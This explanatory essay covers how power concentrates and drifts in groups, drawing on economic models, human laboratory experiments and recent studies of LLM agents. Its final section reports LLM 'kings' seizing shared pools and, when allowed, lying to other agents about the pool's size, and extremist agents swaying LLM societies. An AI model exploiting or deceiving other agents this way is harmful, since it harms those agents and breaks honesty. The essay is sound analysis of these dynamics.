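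A tax on wealth prevents any agent from owning everything, but still allows a great deal of inequality. If every agent pays a fraction χ of its wealth after each trade, and all *N* agents share the proceeds equally, no agent can fall below χ/*N* of the total. With five farms and a tax of 1 percent, each farm always has at least 0.2 percent of the total wealth.

Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, modeled a large population in which wealth is redistributed and the richer party to each trade has better odds, by an amount that grows with the difference in wealth. If this advantage is stronger than the redistribution, the richest agent holds a substantial share of all the wealth, however large the population. That share rises gradually from zero as the advantage grows past the strength of the redistribution. In an earlier model, which gave the richer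 party the same advantage whatever the difference in wealth, the richest agent's share jumped straight to all the wealth.

The kind of tax also matters. *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (Greenberg and Gao, 2023) reports a proof that taxes on the amounts traded are not enough by themselves to prevent concentration in models of this type. When *Yard-Sale exchange on networks* (Bustos-Guajardo and Moukarzel, 2012) let agents trade only with their neighbours, wealth collected with many agents instead of one. *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (2025) cites a similar result in which no two wealthy agents can be neighbours. A valley where farms traded only with their neighbours would have no single dominant farm, but a small farm might still be next to a very large one.

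Greenberg and Gao think such models demonstrate the role of chance in inequality but don't yet explain it, because most of them leave out production and the relation between employers and workers. The agents in the yard-sale model also have no goals for their trades to drift toward. If wealth brings power, the model is relevant to only one premise of the argument for drift, that power can become unequal without anyone seeking it.

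### How the strong can offset a change of rules

Once A is much richer, the small farms may try to protect themselves by changing the rules, for example by giving every farm an equal vote. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models why such a reform may achieve little. It distinguishes de jure power, which political institutions assign, from de facto power, which a group has through its wealth, weapons or ability to organise.

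In their model, a small elite and a large body of citizens compete for control in every period. Both can spend money on de facto power, for example on bribes or on capturing a political party. The citizens' power also varies unpredictably, because a large group can't always act together, and democracy adds a fixed amount to it. The stronger side chooses this period's economic institutions and the next period's political institutions.

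The elite has more reason to spend because each member has more at stake. Suppose 10 landowners employ 1,000 workers, who each produce 1 unit. If the landowners have to compete for workers, each worker earns 1 unit and the landowners earn nothing. If the landowners can hold wages down, suppose a tenth of the output is wasted and the workers get 60 percent of the rest. Each worker then earns 0.54 units and each landowner earns 36. The workers lose 460 units in total and the landowners gain only 360, but each landowner gains almost 80 times what each worker loses.

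The elite's spending can offset a reform completely. Suppose A controls the valley in any year in which its spending exceeds the small farms' strength, which varies. A spends until one more unit would cost more than the extra chance of winning is worth. A new voting rule then adds 10 units to the small farms' strength every year. A responds by spending 10 units more and wins as often as before, so the reform makes A poorer without giving the small farms more control. This holds only if A's money buys as much influence under the new rule and winning is still worth the total cost.

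Acemoglu and Robinson find that the offset is often partial but can be full. A larger democratic bonus can even increase domination, because the elite has more to fear from democracy and spends more to avoid it. If the bonus is large enough, however, democracy can become permanent. When they make political institutions harder to change than economic ones, they also find what they call captured democracy, in which citizens keep their votes but economic institutions still favour the elite.

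Acemoglu and Robinson's main historical example is the American South after the Civil War. Former slaves gained freedom and the vote, but the plantation system survived for decades on low wages, obstacles to moving, disenfranchisement and violence. This fits the model but gives it only limited support, because the model was built with such a case in mind. Acemoglu and Robinson also acknowledge that democratisation in nineteenth-century Britain led to important economic changes, so changing the rules sometimes works.

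### Weights that follow predictions

Power can also shift under an agreement that everyone accepted. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two players with different goals and different beliefs about the world who build a machine to act for both of them. They want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one player without being worse for the other, when each player judges by their own beliefs.

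Critch proves that if the players' beliefs differ, such a machine generally can't give each player's goals a fixed weight. After each observation, it has to multiply each player's weight by the probability that the player had assigned to that observation.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each of them values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second rule, which amounts to a bet on the color, and no robot that puts fixed weights on their preferences can do as well for both of them.

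The same rule can shift a lot of power over time. Suppose A and S install an automatic controller on the dam and give their goals equal weight. A thinks every August has an 80 percent chance of being dry, S thinks 40 percent, and neither changes its mind. After one dry August, the weights are 0.8 to 0.4, so A has two-thirds of the total. After five dry Augusts in a row, they are 32 to 1, and A has 97 percent. If the first August had been wet instead, S would have had three-quarters after it. Both sides would sign this agreement because each expects its own forecasts to do better.

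In this model the weight moves toward the better forecaster, who may be the weaker party. If both players have the same beliefs, it doesn't move. Critch assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so the model doesn't imply that A would profit from owning the only weather station. If the small farms knew A's data were better, they would presumably adopt its forecast and have nothing to bet on.

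A's wealth matters more when the players choose the initial weights. Critch points out that a policy that serves only A is also Pareto optimal. The theorem does not include the disagreement point, which could give A a large initial weight. Accurate forecasts would then increase that weight. Critch also leaves open how to stop players from misreporting their beliefs.

### When the largest member pays

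The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that strength can be a disadvantage in small groups with a common interest. In his account, the small members tend to exploit the large one, because the large member gains enough from a shared good to pay for it alone.

Suppose a flood wall would cost 5 units and protect the whole valley. It is worth 6 units to A and 1 unit to each small farm. No small farm would build it alone, but A would, because A would still come out 1 unit ahead. Each small farm would then gain 1 unit without paying anything. A could threaten to leave the wall unbuilt unless the others contribute, but they know that A would lose by carrying out the threat.

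This works against growing inequality, because A bears costs that its neighbours avoid. The effect applies only to goods that A can't withhold from those who don't pay, so it doesn't apply to the pump. A also decides what to build, and may prefer a wall that protects its late crop to one that protects early vegetables.

Olson's reasoning also explains why the small farms may fail to restrain A, because restraint is a shared good. Suppose a lawsuit over A's pump charges would cost 5 units and save each of the four small farms 2, all at A's expense. Together the farms would gain 3 units after costs, but each would rather let the others pay, and none would sue alone. A would lose 8 units and can decide by itself to spend up to that much on its defence. Acemoglu and Robinson cite Olson when they assume that a small elite has the advantage in buying influence.

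### Coalitions against the strongest

Some groups restrain their strongest members. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that foragers jointly keep would-be leaders in check, which he called a reverse dominance hierarchy. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, contrasts this with capuchin monkeys, whose strongest male eats first and takes whichever mates he chooses. Weapons help people resist such an individual, because a slight person with a pistol can defeat a much stronger one. In the contest function, this makes differences in bodily strength less decisive.

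Boehm also thought that domineering people usually hide their inclinations when others would punish them, but keep those inclinations and pass them on. If so, they may try to dominate others again when the coalition weakens. His account is an interpretation of human societies and doesn't specify how strong a coalition has to be to restrain them.

Hendrycks proposes a similar coalition to restrain selfish AI agents, but says it works only as long as no agent is stronger than the rest combined. He warns that power is often highly concentrated, giving the example of eight billionaires who own as much as the poorest half of the world's people.

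We can test this condition with the contest function. Suppose A has 40 units and each small farm has 15, so that A is stronger than any two of them but weaker than all four:

| Against A | Units on each side | Coalition's chance, *k* = 1 | Coalition's chance, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One farm | 15 to 40 | 27% | 12% |
| Two farms | 30 to 40 | 43% | 36% |
| Three farms | 45 to 40 | 53% | 56% |
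| Four farms | 60 to 40 | 60% | 69% |
| Three farms, with the fourth on A's side | 45 to 55 | 45% | 40% |

A meets Hendrycks's condition throughout, but it can still become the favourite by winning over a single farm, because the outcome depends on which coalition actually forms rather than which could form. His claim that a weaker coalition is useless is also too strong unless conflict is very decisive. If A had 60 units and the others had 40 in total, their joint chance of winning would be 40 percent when *k* = 1, 31 percent when *k* = 2 and 16 percent when *k* = 4. A coalition that would probably lose a fight can therefore still get its members a better bargain.

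A strong agent has reason to keep the others apart. *The Foundations of Political Realism* (Poulshock, 2019) models power as a stock that agents spend on strengthening or weakening one another. Among three equal agents, each does best when the other two fight. This is weak evidence because Poulshock chose the model's parameters to produce the behaviour he expected, although the best and worst arrangements stayed much the same when he varied the parameters.

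Coalitions can also have a lasting effect on inequality. Greenberg and Gao describe a model by Lim and Min in which a poorer agent gathers partners from its own class before trading with a richer one. The poorer agent's chance of winning then equals the coalition's share of the wealth in that exchange. Without these coalitions, the middle of the income distribution disappears, leaving a poor group and a rich group.

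### What decides between growth and restraint

How fast A's advantage grows depends on the returns to power, meaning how much more A wins for each addition to what it has. Even when the returns favour A, a modest offset can stop its advantage from growing. In the first example, with *k* = 2, A's share rose from 60 to 60.8 percent in a year. A yearly tax of about 2 percent on all wealth, with the proceeds shared equally among the five farms, would have kept it at 60 percent.

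A must also be able to turn its wealth into power over the decision. Under a majority vote with one vote per farm, the June release stays at 80 percent whether A owns 60 or 89 percent of the valley. A's growing wealth changes the release only if A can use it to buy votes, take over the chair, own the only forecast or make the others depend on its pump. A ban on buying votes removes one of these options, but A may then spend more on another, as the elite does in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

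The cost of forming a coalition depends partly on what its members arranged beforehand. If the small farms had already agreed to split all legal costs, each would pay 1.25 units toward the lawsuit over the pump and gain 2, so all of them would want to sue. Even with the same resources, whether the four farms can restrain A therefore depends on whether they can hold one another to such an agreement.

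Weaker agents may also be able to leave. Acemoglu and Robinson find that the elite is less likely to dominate when workers can easily move, because the elite then gains less from repression. Suppose the workers in the earlier example could earn 0.8 units elsewhere, after the cost of moving. The landowners would have to pay them at least 0.8 of the 0.9 units that each produces, so each landowner's gain would fall from 36 units to 10. The landowners would then have less reason to spend money on political power, even if no worker ever left. But exit can also help the strong, as when owners can move their capital abroad, out of the government's reach. It can also weaken those who stay. If one of the four small farms leaves the valley with its 15 units, the remaining coalition faces A with 45 units instead of 60.

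## Laboratory experiments with people

The models show how unequal power would affect agents who behave as assumed. To find out how it affects people, an experimenter can give one member of a group an advantage, keep everything else the same, and compare that group with one whose members are equals. Nobody could make this comparison by watching Farm A. In most of the experiments, the experimenter also pays participants according to the result, and so knows what each of them wants.

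### Moving last and taking from the fund

In *Bosses and Kings* (2011), Cox, Ostrom and Walker divided 280 students at two American universities into 70 groups of four. In one version of their game, each player starts with $10 and decides how much to put into a group fund. The experimenters triple the contributions and share the fund equally among the four players. A player who puts in $1 gets only 75 cents back, so players who cared only about their own earnings would contribute nothing. But each dollar contributed gains the group $2, so the group earns $120 if everybody contributes everything and $40 if nobody contributes.

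The other version has the same payoffs but starts with $120 in a common pool. Each player can take money out, and gains $1 for every $3 removed.

In some groups, all four players had equal power and chose at the same time. In others, one player was a "boss", who had the same options as the other three but chose after seeing what they had done. In the remaining groups, this last player was a "king", who could also take whatever the others had put into the fund or left in it. Taking $3 from the fund gave the king $1 but reduced each player's share by 75 cents, so the king gained 25 cents and each of the others lost 75. Each group played once and anonymously, so players could not build reputations or take revenge.

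Groups of equals earned well over $40. Groups with a king earned significantly less in both versions. Having a boss lowered the group's earnings in the public-good version, at the edge of statistical significance, and had no clear effect in the common-pool version. The power to take therefore reduced earnings more than the advantage of moving last did.

Cox and colleagues give the players' average choices for three of the games with a boss or king, and the average earnings follow from these:

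| | Each of the other three leaves in the fund | Last mover adds or takes | Last mover earns | Each of the others earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boss, public good | $16.44 | adds $10.62 | $21.4 | $19.5 |
| King, public good | $15.84 | takes $0.63 | $21.9 | $16.4 |
| King, common pool | $13.41 | takes $18.16 | $21.6 | $11.0 |

The amounts in the fund are given after tripling, and a player could leave at most $30. The average king took $18.16 more than the $30 that any other player could have taken.

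The last mover earned about the same in all three games, while the others earned much less under a king. This is partly because the game is designed so that two of every three dollars a king takes disappear. Water that Farm A takes from its neighbours does not disappear, so A would gain more than the kings did.

The two king games offer the same choices and payoffs, but the kings took far more from the common pool when the money started there than when the players started with their own money. Cox and colleagues explain this by reciprocity. Any contribution from a player's own money is generous toward the king, whereas taking anything out of the pool is ungenerous, even if the player leaves as much as a contributor would have put in. Whether powerful people use their power for themselves may therefore depend on how they interpret others' behaviour as well as on what they stand to gain.

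The two king games had 19 groups each, while the other games had only seven to nine. Cox and colleagues doubled the number of groups in the king games after noticing a difference between the two, to check that it wasn't due to chance in a small sample. The extra groups make the averages more reliable, but because the researchers decided to add them after seeing the data, a false positive is more likely than the reported significance level (p = 0.04) suggests.

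### Unequal power to punish

*Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010) comes closer to coercion than a game with a king, who takes money but punishes nobody. In its public-good game, players can punish one another, and some players' punishments do more damage than others'. For example, each unit that A spends on punishment might cost the target 6 units, while each unit that B, C or D spends costs the target 2. The fair comparison is with a group in which each unit anyone spends costs the target 3, because the average is the same.

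Groups whose members had unequal power to punish cooperated as much as equal groups, and were just as efficient, when the average power was the same. In an earlier draft, Nikiforakis and colleagues also report that punishment kept cooperation from decaying even when this power was unequal.

But it did affect how earnings were divided. The strong players contributed about as much as the others, punished more and earned more. Since everyone gets the same return from the public good, and punishing normally costs money, the strong players probably earned more because they lost less to punishment by others. Measuring only the group's total would miss this advantage. The earlier draft reported that strong players contributed less than weak ones, so it's unclear whether they also took advantage of the others' contributions.

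The strong players' success is notable because people who pay to punish finish many two-player games with less than those who don't, as Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016) point out in *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*.

The results may look reassuring partly because the players' goals overlap. Each player gains when the others contribute, so a strong player who punishes free riders also helps the rest of the group. But Farm A wants a late release that its neighbours don't, and the experiment doesn't show how Farm A would use an equally effective punishment.

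### The flying club's agenda

The best-known experiment on agenda control began with a real decision. The lawyer Michael Levine and the economist Charles Plott belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose a new fleet of aircraft. Their paper *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) explains that preliminary meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and that members disagreed strongly about these. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Levine and Plott had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda, and the club chose the kind of fleet they wanted.

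With so many options, a group can't vote on every pair, but it can vote on a series of questions that each eliminate a set of options. The order of the questions can then change which option wins, as the farms' three possible repairs show. B's favourite is the dam, C's is the canal and D's is the road. Suppose the chair first asks whether to spend the money on the waterworks, meaning the dam or the canal, or on the road. If each farm votes for the set that contains its favourite, B and C choose the waterworks. The dam then beats the canal with the votes of B and D. The canal would have won if the first question had grouped it with the road, and the road would have won if the first question had grouped it with the dam.

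A chair who uses this method also has to know how people vote when a question covers several options. If each farm instead votes against the set that contains its least favourite repair (the dam for C, the canal for D), C and D both reject the waterworks and the road wins at once. Plott and Levine therefore built a model in which voters follow several such rules of thumb, and used it to design agendas.

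The club voted only once and might have chosen the same fleet under a different agenda, so its vote can't show that the agenda decided the result. The laboratory experiments that followed could test the agenda's effect more directly because the experimenters knew the participants' preferences. Plott and Levine concluded that controlling the agenda can be enough to control a group's decision "within a range of circumstances", but they didn't know how wide this range was.

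Participants in the early experiments could say little to one another, and several theories predicted that the agenda would matter less if they could talk. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (Cohen, Levine and Plott, 1978) tested this prediction with a design that made discussion easy, and found that the agenda was still a predominant factor in what the groups chose.

Theorists have also argued that voters who look ahead can greatly reduce a chair's power. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that this argument covers only one type of agenda. It adds that real legislatures often use other types, which give the chair more influence even over strategic voters. The chair's influence can also begin before the first vote, since a group often narrows its choices through a committee report, common consent or a decision by the chair, as *Agenda Influence and its Implications*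 (1977) notes.

In *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, Kormendi and Plott (1980) compared committees using simple majority rule with committees using a closed rule, which restricts proposals. They predicted the results with the core, which is the set of options that no group with the power to change the decision would agree to replace. In the valley's vote on the August release, the core contains only the median farm's 5 units if any farm can make proposals. If only A can, it contains every level from 5 to A's ideal of 10, because A won't propose a reduction and a majority won't accept an increase. Kormendi and Plott found that the core predicted the committees' choices fairly well under both rules.

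### Why proposers ask for less

In bargaining experiments, one member makes a proposal and the others can refuse it. Suppose five farms have 100 units of water to divide. They draw lots to decide who makes a proposal, which needs three votes to pass. If it fails, they draw again. Before each draw, all the farms have the same prospects, so each can expect 20 units on average. A proposer can therefore offer 20 units to each of two other farms and keep 60.

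Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer (2003), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, tested a model of this kind with and without a right to amend proposals. Proposers got more than the members who voted with them, but the split was much more equal than the model predicted. Without amendments, groups increasingly formed coalitions just large enough to pass a proposal, as the model predicted. Allowing amendments spread the benefits more evenly but made agreement take longer.

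Kagel and his co-authors (2011) found a similar pattern in a game where members bargained over both a policy and money. The results were closer to an equal split between coalition partners than to the standard prediction. Having money to divide helped the members compromise and increased the total benefit, even after subtracting the cost of that money.

The right to refuse explains much of this. In the water example, a farm that turns down 20 units can expect 20 from the next round. It loses nothing on average by refusing, so even a slight dislike of unfair offers is enough to make it say no. Suppose each of the two farms independently has a 70 percent chance of accepting 20 units. Both then accept only 49 percent of the time, and the proposer expects 0.49 × 60 + 0.51 × 20 = 39.6 units. If both farms would certainly accept 30, offering them that much leaves the proposer with a certain 40.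 Even a proposer who cares only about its own water should therefore make the more generous offer.

This protection weakens when people lose more by refusing. If a failed vote left the farms with nothing, a farm that refused 20 units would lose all 20, so the proposer could ask for more. These experiments therefore show that a proposer has less power when the others lose little by refusing, but not that people resist every agenda setter.

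### One person whom everyone hears

In DeGroot's model of opinion, a group's final belief can depend heavily on one central member, whether or not that member is right. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested this online with more than 1,300 people. Groups of 40 answered questions with a correct numerical answer, such as how many sweets were in a jar. People in the networked groups first gave an independent estimate, then had two chances to revise it after seeing information about their neighbours' estimates. Everyone in the decentralised networks had the same number of neighbours, while in the centralised networks one person's estimate reached everybody.

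The decentralised groups became more accurate on average as their members influenced one another. Members whose first estimates were better tended to revise them less. In DeGroot's terms, they gave their own beliefs more weight and so gained influence.

The centralised groups moved toward the central person's estimate, which made some groups more accurate and others less. Suppose the small farms expect 4 dry weeks on average and the true number will be 6. If A forecasts 10, a little influence from A improves the group's estimate, but too much makes it overshoot. If A forecasts 2, any influence from A makes the estimate worse.

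The experiment supports the claim that a central position gives a person power over what a group believes about facts. But the person in the centre had no reason to mislead anyone, so the experiment shows a group falling into error rather than drifting toward a powerful member's goals. The task also had a correct answer, so the results provide little evidence about influence over what people want.

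### Positions in a network of trades

Cook and Emerson (1978), in *Power, Equity and Commitment in Exchange Networks*, tested whether a position with better alternatives is enough to give someone power. Participants negotiated trades in small networks. In some networks every position was equally good, while in others one position had better alternatives than the rest. People in the better position obtained better terms. Commitments to particular partners limited this advantage, as did concern about equity once participants knew what the others were earning.

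A commitment protects the weaker side because it stops the stronger one from making its partners compete. In the pump example, A gets nearly everything because B1 and B2 keep outbidding each other. If A always deals with B1, out of habit or loyalty, B2's offers no longer force B1 to offer more.

It is easy to assume that the most central person in a network has the most power. Cook, Emerson and two colleagues (1983) showed in *The Distribution of Power in Exchange Networks* that this can be wrong. The point is clearest with five people in a chain:

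B1 – C1 – D – C2 – B2

Each pair of neighbours can divide 10 units, but each person can make only one trade per round. D, in the middle, has two possible partners, and so do C1 and C2. But B1, D and B2 can trade only with C1 or C2, so three people compete for two partners and one of them is always left without a trade. C1 and C2 can therefore each demand nearly all of the 10 units. The experiment confirmed that C1 and C2, the positions next to the centre, held the power.

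In these experiments, the experimenter assigns people to positions, so the advantage can be attributed to the position itself. Outside the laboratory, the owner of the only pump may also be the richest farmer and the best negotiator, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from owning the pump.

### How far the results apply elsewhere

The experiments used small rewards, although money may matter less than expected. Kormendi and Plott induced preferences without paying participants, and their control committees behaved much like other researchers' paid committees. This doesn't show how people would behave if they could lose something as valuable as a farm.

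The experiments were also short. The kings made a single decision, and Becker's participants revised their estimates twice. Such experiments can show that a powerful member changes what a group does in the short term, but not whether that member's advantage will grow over ten years or whether the weaker members will eventually find other partners, organise or leave.

The experimenters also decided who had power and where the money came from. People may feel more entitled to use an advantage they have earned. Cox and colleagues describe two studies of a related trust game, in which one player acts first and another decides how much to give back. When the experimenters provided the money, the second players returned about as much in the common-property version as in the private-property version. When participants had earned the money through a task, the second players were significantly less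 cooperative with common property. The studies also differed in another way, so earning the money may not explain the whole change.

A concern for fairness may restrain powerful agents less when they are not individual people. The average king in the public-good game took almost none of what the others had contributed. A king who cared only about money would have taken all of it and earned $25.8 instead of $21.9, while the others would have earned $4.7 each instead of $16.4. A firm under pressure to maximise profit might also take everything. Researchers have begun to put LLM agents, which are large language models set up to pursue goals by acting, in the same roles.

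But if the other players had known that the king was selfish, they would have had no reason to contribute, and everyone, including the king, would have ended up with $10. A strong agent can therefore lose by being selfish, provided the weaker agents know it is selfish and can withhold something it needs. The small farms could not protect themselves this way from an owner who already controlled all the water.

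Of the four forms of power, agenda control has the strongest causal support from the laboratory. When experimenters changed the agenda without interfering with participants' preferences or votes, the group's decision changed. The effect persisted when participants discussed the decision openly. Structural power has nearly as much support, because changing a person's position changed the terms they could get, although fairness and loyalty reduced the effect.

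The evidence for coercion is weaker because the games test taking and punishing more than threats, and the two main studies have conflicting results on whether unequal power makes the whole group poorer. The evidence for ideological power is good where it concerns beliefs about facts. It is much harder to test with these methods whether a powerful member can change what others want, because experimenters who set people's goals by paying them can't also observe those goals change.

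## Simulations and experiments with AI agents

The human kings in Cox, Ostrom and Walker's experiment played a single round, so they had no later rounds to save the resource for. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, adapted the game for LLM agents and repeated it for up to 12 rounds. In this version, a king who takes everything early destroys a resource that the king will also need later.

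### A king over a shared pool

Four agents share a pool that starts at $120. In each round, an agent can take up to $30 in steps of $3. Whatever remains then doubles, up to a maximum of $120, so a full pool recovers completely as long as the group takes no more than $60. If less than $12 remains, the pool is gone and the game ends. In each round an agent earns

(what it takes) / 3 + (what everyone leaves in the pool) / 4.

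As in the human game, taking money costs the group more than it brings the taker. The group earns the most, $1,440, if nobody takes anything for 12 rounds. If the group takes half the pool in each of the first 11 rounds and all of it in the last, it earns $920.

Borah compared four conditions. Three repeat the human game, with four equals, a "boss" over three "workers", or a "king" over three "peasants". In the fourth, the king also tells the peasants how large the pool is before they choose. The king may lie, and the peasants know this.

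The same language model plays all four members of a group. Borah ran each condition five times with each of eleven models, and counted a group as surviving if it reached the twelfth round:

| Groups that survived, out of five | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
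| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models, out of 55 | 52 | 36 | 15 | 7 |

The survival rate was on average 34.5 percent lower under a boss than among equals, 72.7 percent lower under a king and 87.3 percent lower under a king who could lie. The average over the three conditions is 64.9 percent. The 87.3 percent figure is an average over the eleven models, although Borah describes the loss as "up to" that amount. Most models' survival rates fell from 100 percent to zero in at least one condition.

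The five runs are weaker evidence than five separate groups of people would be. Borah set the models to give their most likely answer each time, and some models produced the same result in all five runs. Most of the models also date from 2024 or 2025.

### Who gained

The survival rate shows whether the pool lasted, but drift depends on who got what. Borah reports each group's total earnings and an index of how equally its members shared them. If the three weaker agents earned the same amount, we can work out what each side earned:

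| | Boss or king | Each of the others | Each agent among equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with a boss | $293 | $216 | $231 |
| GPT-4o with a king | $276 | $226 | $263 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash with a king | $192 | $241 | $230 |
| Gemma-3-27B with a king | $31 | $3 | $174 |

GPT-5's groups drifted toward the boss's goals. All of them survived, and they earned slightly more in total than groups of equals, but the boss earned about $62 more than an equal would have, and each worker about $15 less. The boss took about $30 in every round. For the pool to recover, the workers could take only $30 between them, so each took about $9, the largest permitted amount that fit. Among equals, each agent could have taken $15. The workers could not talk to the boss, and the boss had made no threat. They still left room for the boss's demand from the first round, much as the farms that depend on A's pump plant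 their crops late without A having to ask. DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemini groups with a boss show the same pattern, and counting survivors would not reveal it in any of the four models.

GPT-4o's groups seem to have drifted toward the king's interests, although the split varied between runs. Gemini's king could have taken everything but earned less than its peasants. The peasants took more than an equal share in every round, while the king did so in only one. The king's power did not cause drift here because the king did not use it for its own gain.

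Gemma's groups collapsed when the king took the $93 left after the peasants had taken $9 each, which ended the game. The king earned $31, compared with $23.25 if it had taken nothing that round, so it gave up eleven more rounds for a gain of $7.75. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, this is conflict, because everyone, including the king, could have done better. Most of the study's headline loss comes from collapses of this kind.

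The models could solve the problem when Borah posed it as a quiz. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions, but as king it took an average of about $73 in the first round. The six models that took the quiz also preferred the sustainable strategy to an immediate grab in 92 to 96 percent of questions. The gap may arise because the game's prompts give each agent the formula for its earnings "this month" and the number of months left, but do not tell it what to aim for, so a king that maximises this month's earnings is not going against any goal it was given.

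GPT-4o's kings had more foresight, but they held back only because they needed the pool for later rounds, and a known end date removed that reason. They typically took about $15 a round through round 11 and then about $75 in round 12, explaining that the pool no longer had to recover. The peasants reasoned the same way.

Borah also reports that GPT-4o's kings came closest to human ones, because they took $17.40 in the first round and kings in the original experiment took $18.16. But the human figure counts only what kings took beyond the first $30, so their full average was about $48. Of the six models Borah compared with people, four took less than $48 in the first round and two took more. Since the human kings played only one round, the comparison doesn't show whether the models or the people are greedier.

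### What lying added

When the king could announce the size of the pool, it had power over the others' beliefs as well as over the pool. Kings from six models gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Five of the six mostly understated the pool, which encourages peasants to take less and leaves more for the king. Their instructions allowed false announcements, so the experiment tests whether a model lies when it has permission, not whether it lies against its instructions.

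In those six models, lying did not detectably make the pool run out sooner. Groups lasted 4.5 rounds on average under an ordinary king and 3.8 under one who could lie, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But earnings became less equal, and the king took a larger part of what the peasants had left. Borah therefore concludes that lying mainly redistributes a pool that an unlimited king was likely to destroy anyway.

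### A few agents who never change their minds

An agent can also influence a group without special rights. In the opinion models, a member who never changes its opinion can eventually bring everyone else to share it. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* with 104 LLM agents, a few of which were told to hold an extreme position whatever the others said.

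In one scenario, the agents discussed a congressional election and rated six political attitudes on a seven-point scale, including their willingness to spread misinformation. With five extremists in the population, the average moved toward the extreme by 2.8 to 2.9 points when the agents ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen3.6-Plus. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 it moved by only 0.9. In a scenario about a financial crisis, the number of extremists hardly mattered:

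| Extremists among 104 agents | Average shift toward the extreme |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 points |
| 5 | 2.83 points |
| 10 | 2.83 points |

Chen and colleagues measured the shift from a survey taken before the agents had any discussion, and they did not run the same discussion without extremists. The results therefore don't establish that a single agent can sway a hundred others. Agents who read about mortgage defaults and hidden bank losses might become more alarmed on their own, and the flat figures are what we would expect if the discussion caused most of the shift.

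A central position made little difference in some settings. In an epidemic scenario, Chen and colleagues gave the extremist roles to the agents with the most connections. The shift barely changed under one model of how messages spread. It rose from about 3.2 points to 3.7 under another model, in which agents can stop passing a message on. These figures also lack a comparison without extremists.

Chen and colleagues did run that comparison for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents do well if both cooperate, but each does better by defecting. With GPT-5.5, agents cooperated 95.4 percent of the time without extremists and 83.0 percent with five extremists who always defected. The extremists' own defections account for almost 5 points of that drop. Cooperation among the other agents still fell from 95 percent to about 87, so the extremists changed how the others behaved. The average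 payoff also fell, but Chen and colleagues do not report whether the extremists earned more than they would have by cooperating. The game is therefore evidence that the extremists influenced the other agents and harmed the group, but not that the group drifted toward the extremists' goals.

### Majorities that outlast their cause

A minority's influence can last after the minority has gone. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) had groups of LLM agents choose between two opinions. They picked one agent at a time at random, showed it every other agent's current opinion and asked which of the two it supported. The agents had no memory and gave no arguments. The study covered nine models and one hundred pairs of opinions, on topics from gun control to cats and dogs.

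Two numbers described the agents' choices well in almost every case. Let *m* be the share of the group that holds the first opinion minus the share that holds the second, so *m* runs from −1 to 1. An agent chooses the first opinion with probability

*P* = ½ {1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]}.

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number *β* measures how strongly the agents follow the majority, and *h* measures their own leaning toward the first opinion.

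Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the first opinion 60 percent of the time, and the group usually settles on it. But if 90 percent of the group already holds the second opinion, an agent chooses the first only 6 percent of the time. The group then keeps the second opinion, with about 97 percent holding it, even though its members would not have settled on it by themselves.

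Whether a group can get stuck depends on the balance between the two forces. It can if *β* is greater than 1 and the size of *h* is less than

√(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*),

where artanh reverses tanh. When *β* is 2, this limit is 0.27. A leaning of 0.1 is below it, while a leaning of 0.3 would always bring the group back.

The share of opinion pairs below the limit was over 60 percent for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues call a stuck group "misaligned", meaning only that it holds the opposite of its usual view. The usual view isn't necessarily the better one, and neither view is better in the case of cats and dogs.

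De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents and later removed them. In one test about gender, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary ones, and the group kept its new opinion after they left. In a test about renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The researchers report that a stubborn group of less than 10 percent is enough in some cases, although their worked example took far more.

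By their formula, 15 stubborn agents would tip the 50 ordinary agents in the example above into the second opinion. Removing the stubborn agents would not restore the first opinion, but adding 6 stubborn agents who hold the first opinion would. Fewer are needed to switch the group back because the ordinary agents already lean toward the first opinion.

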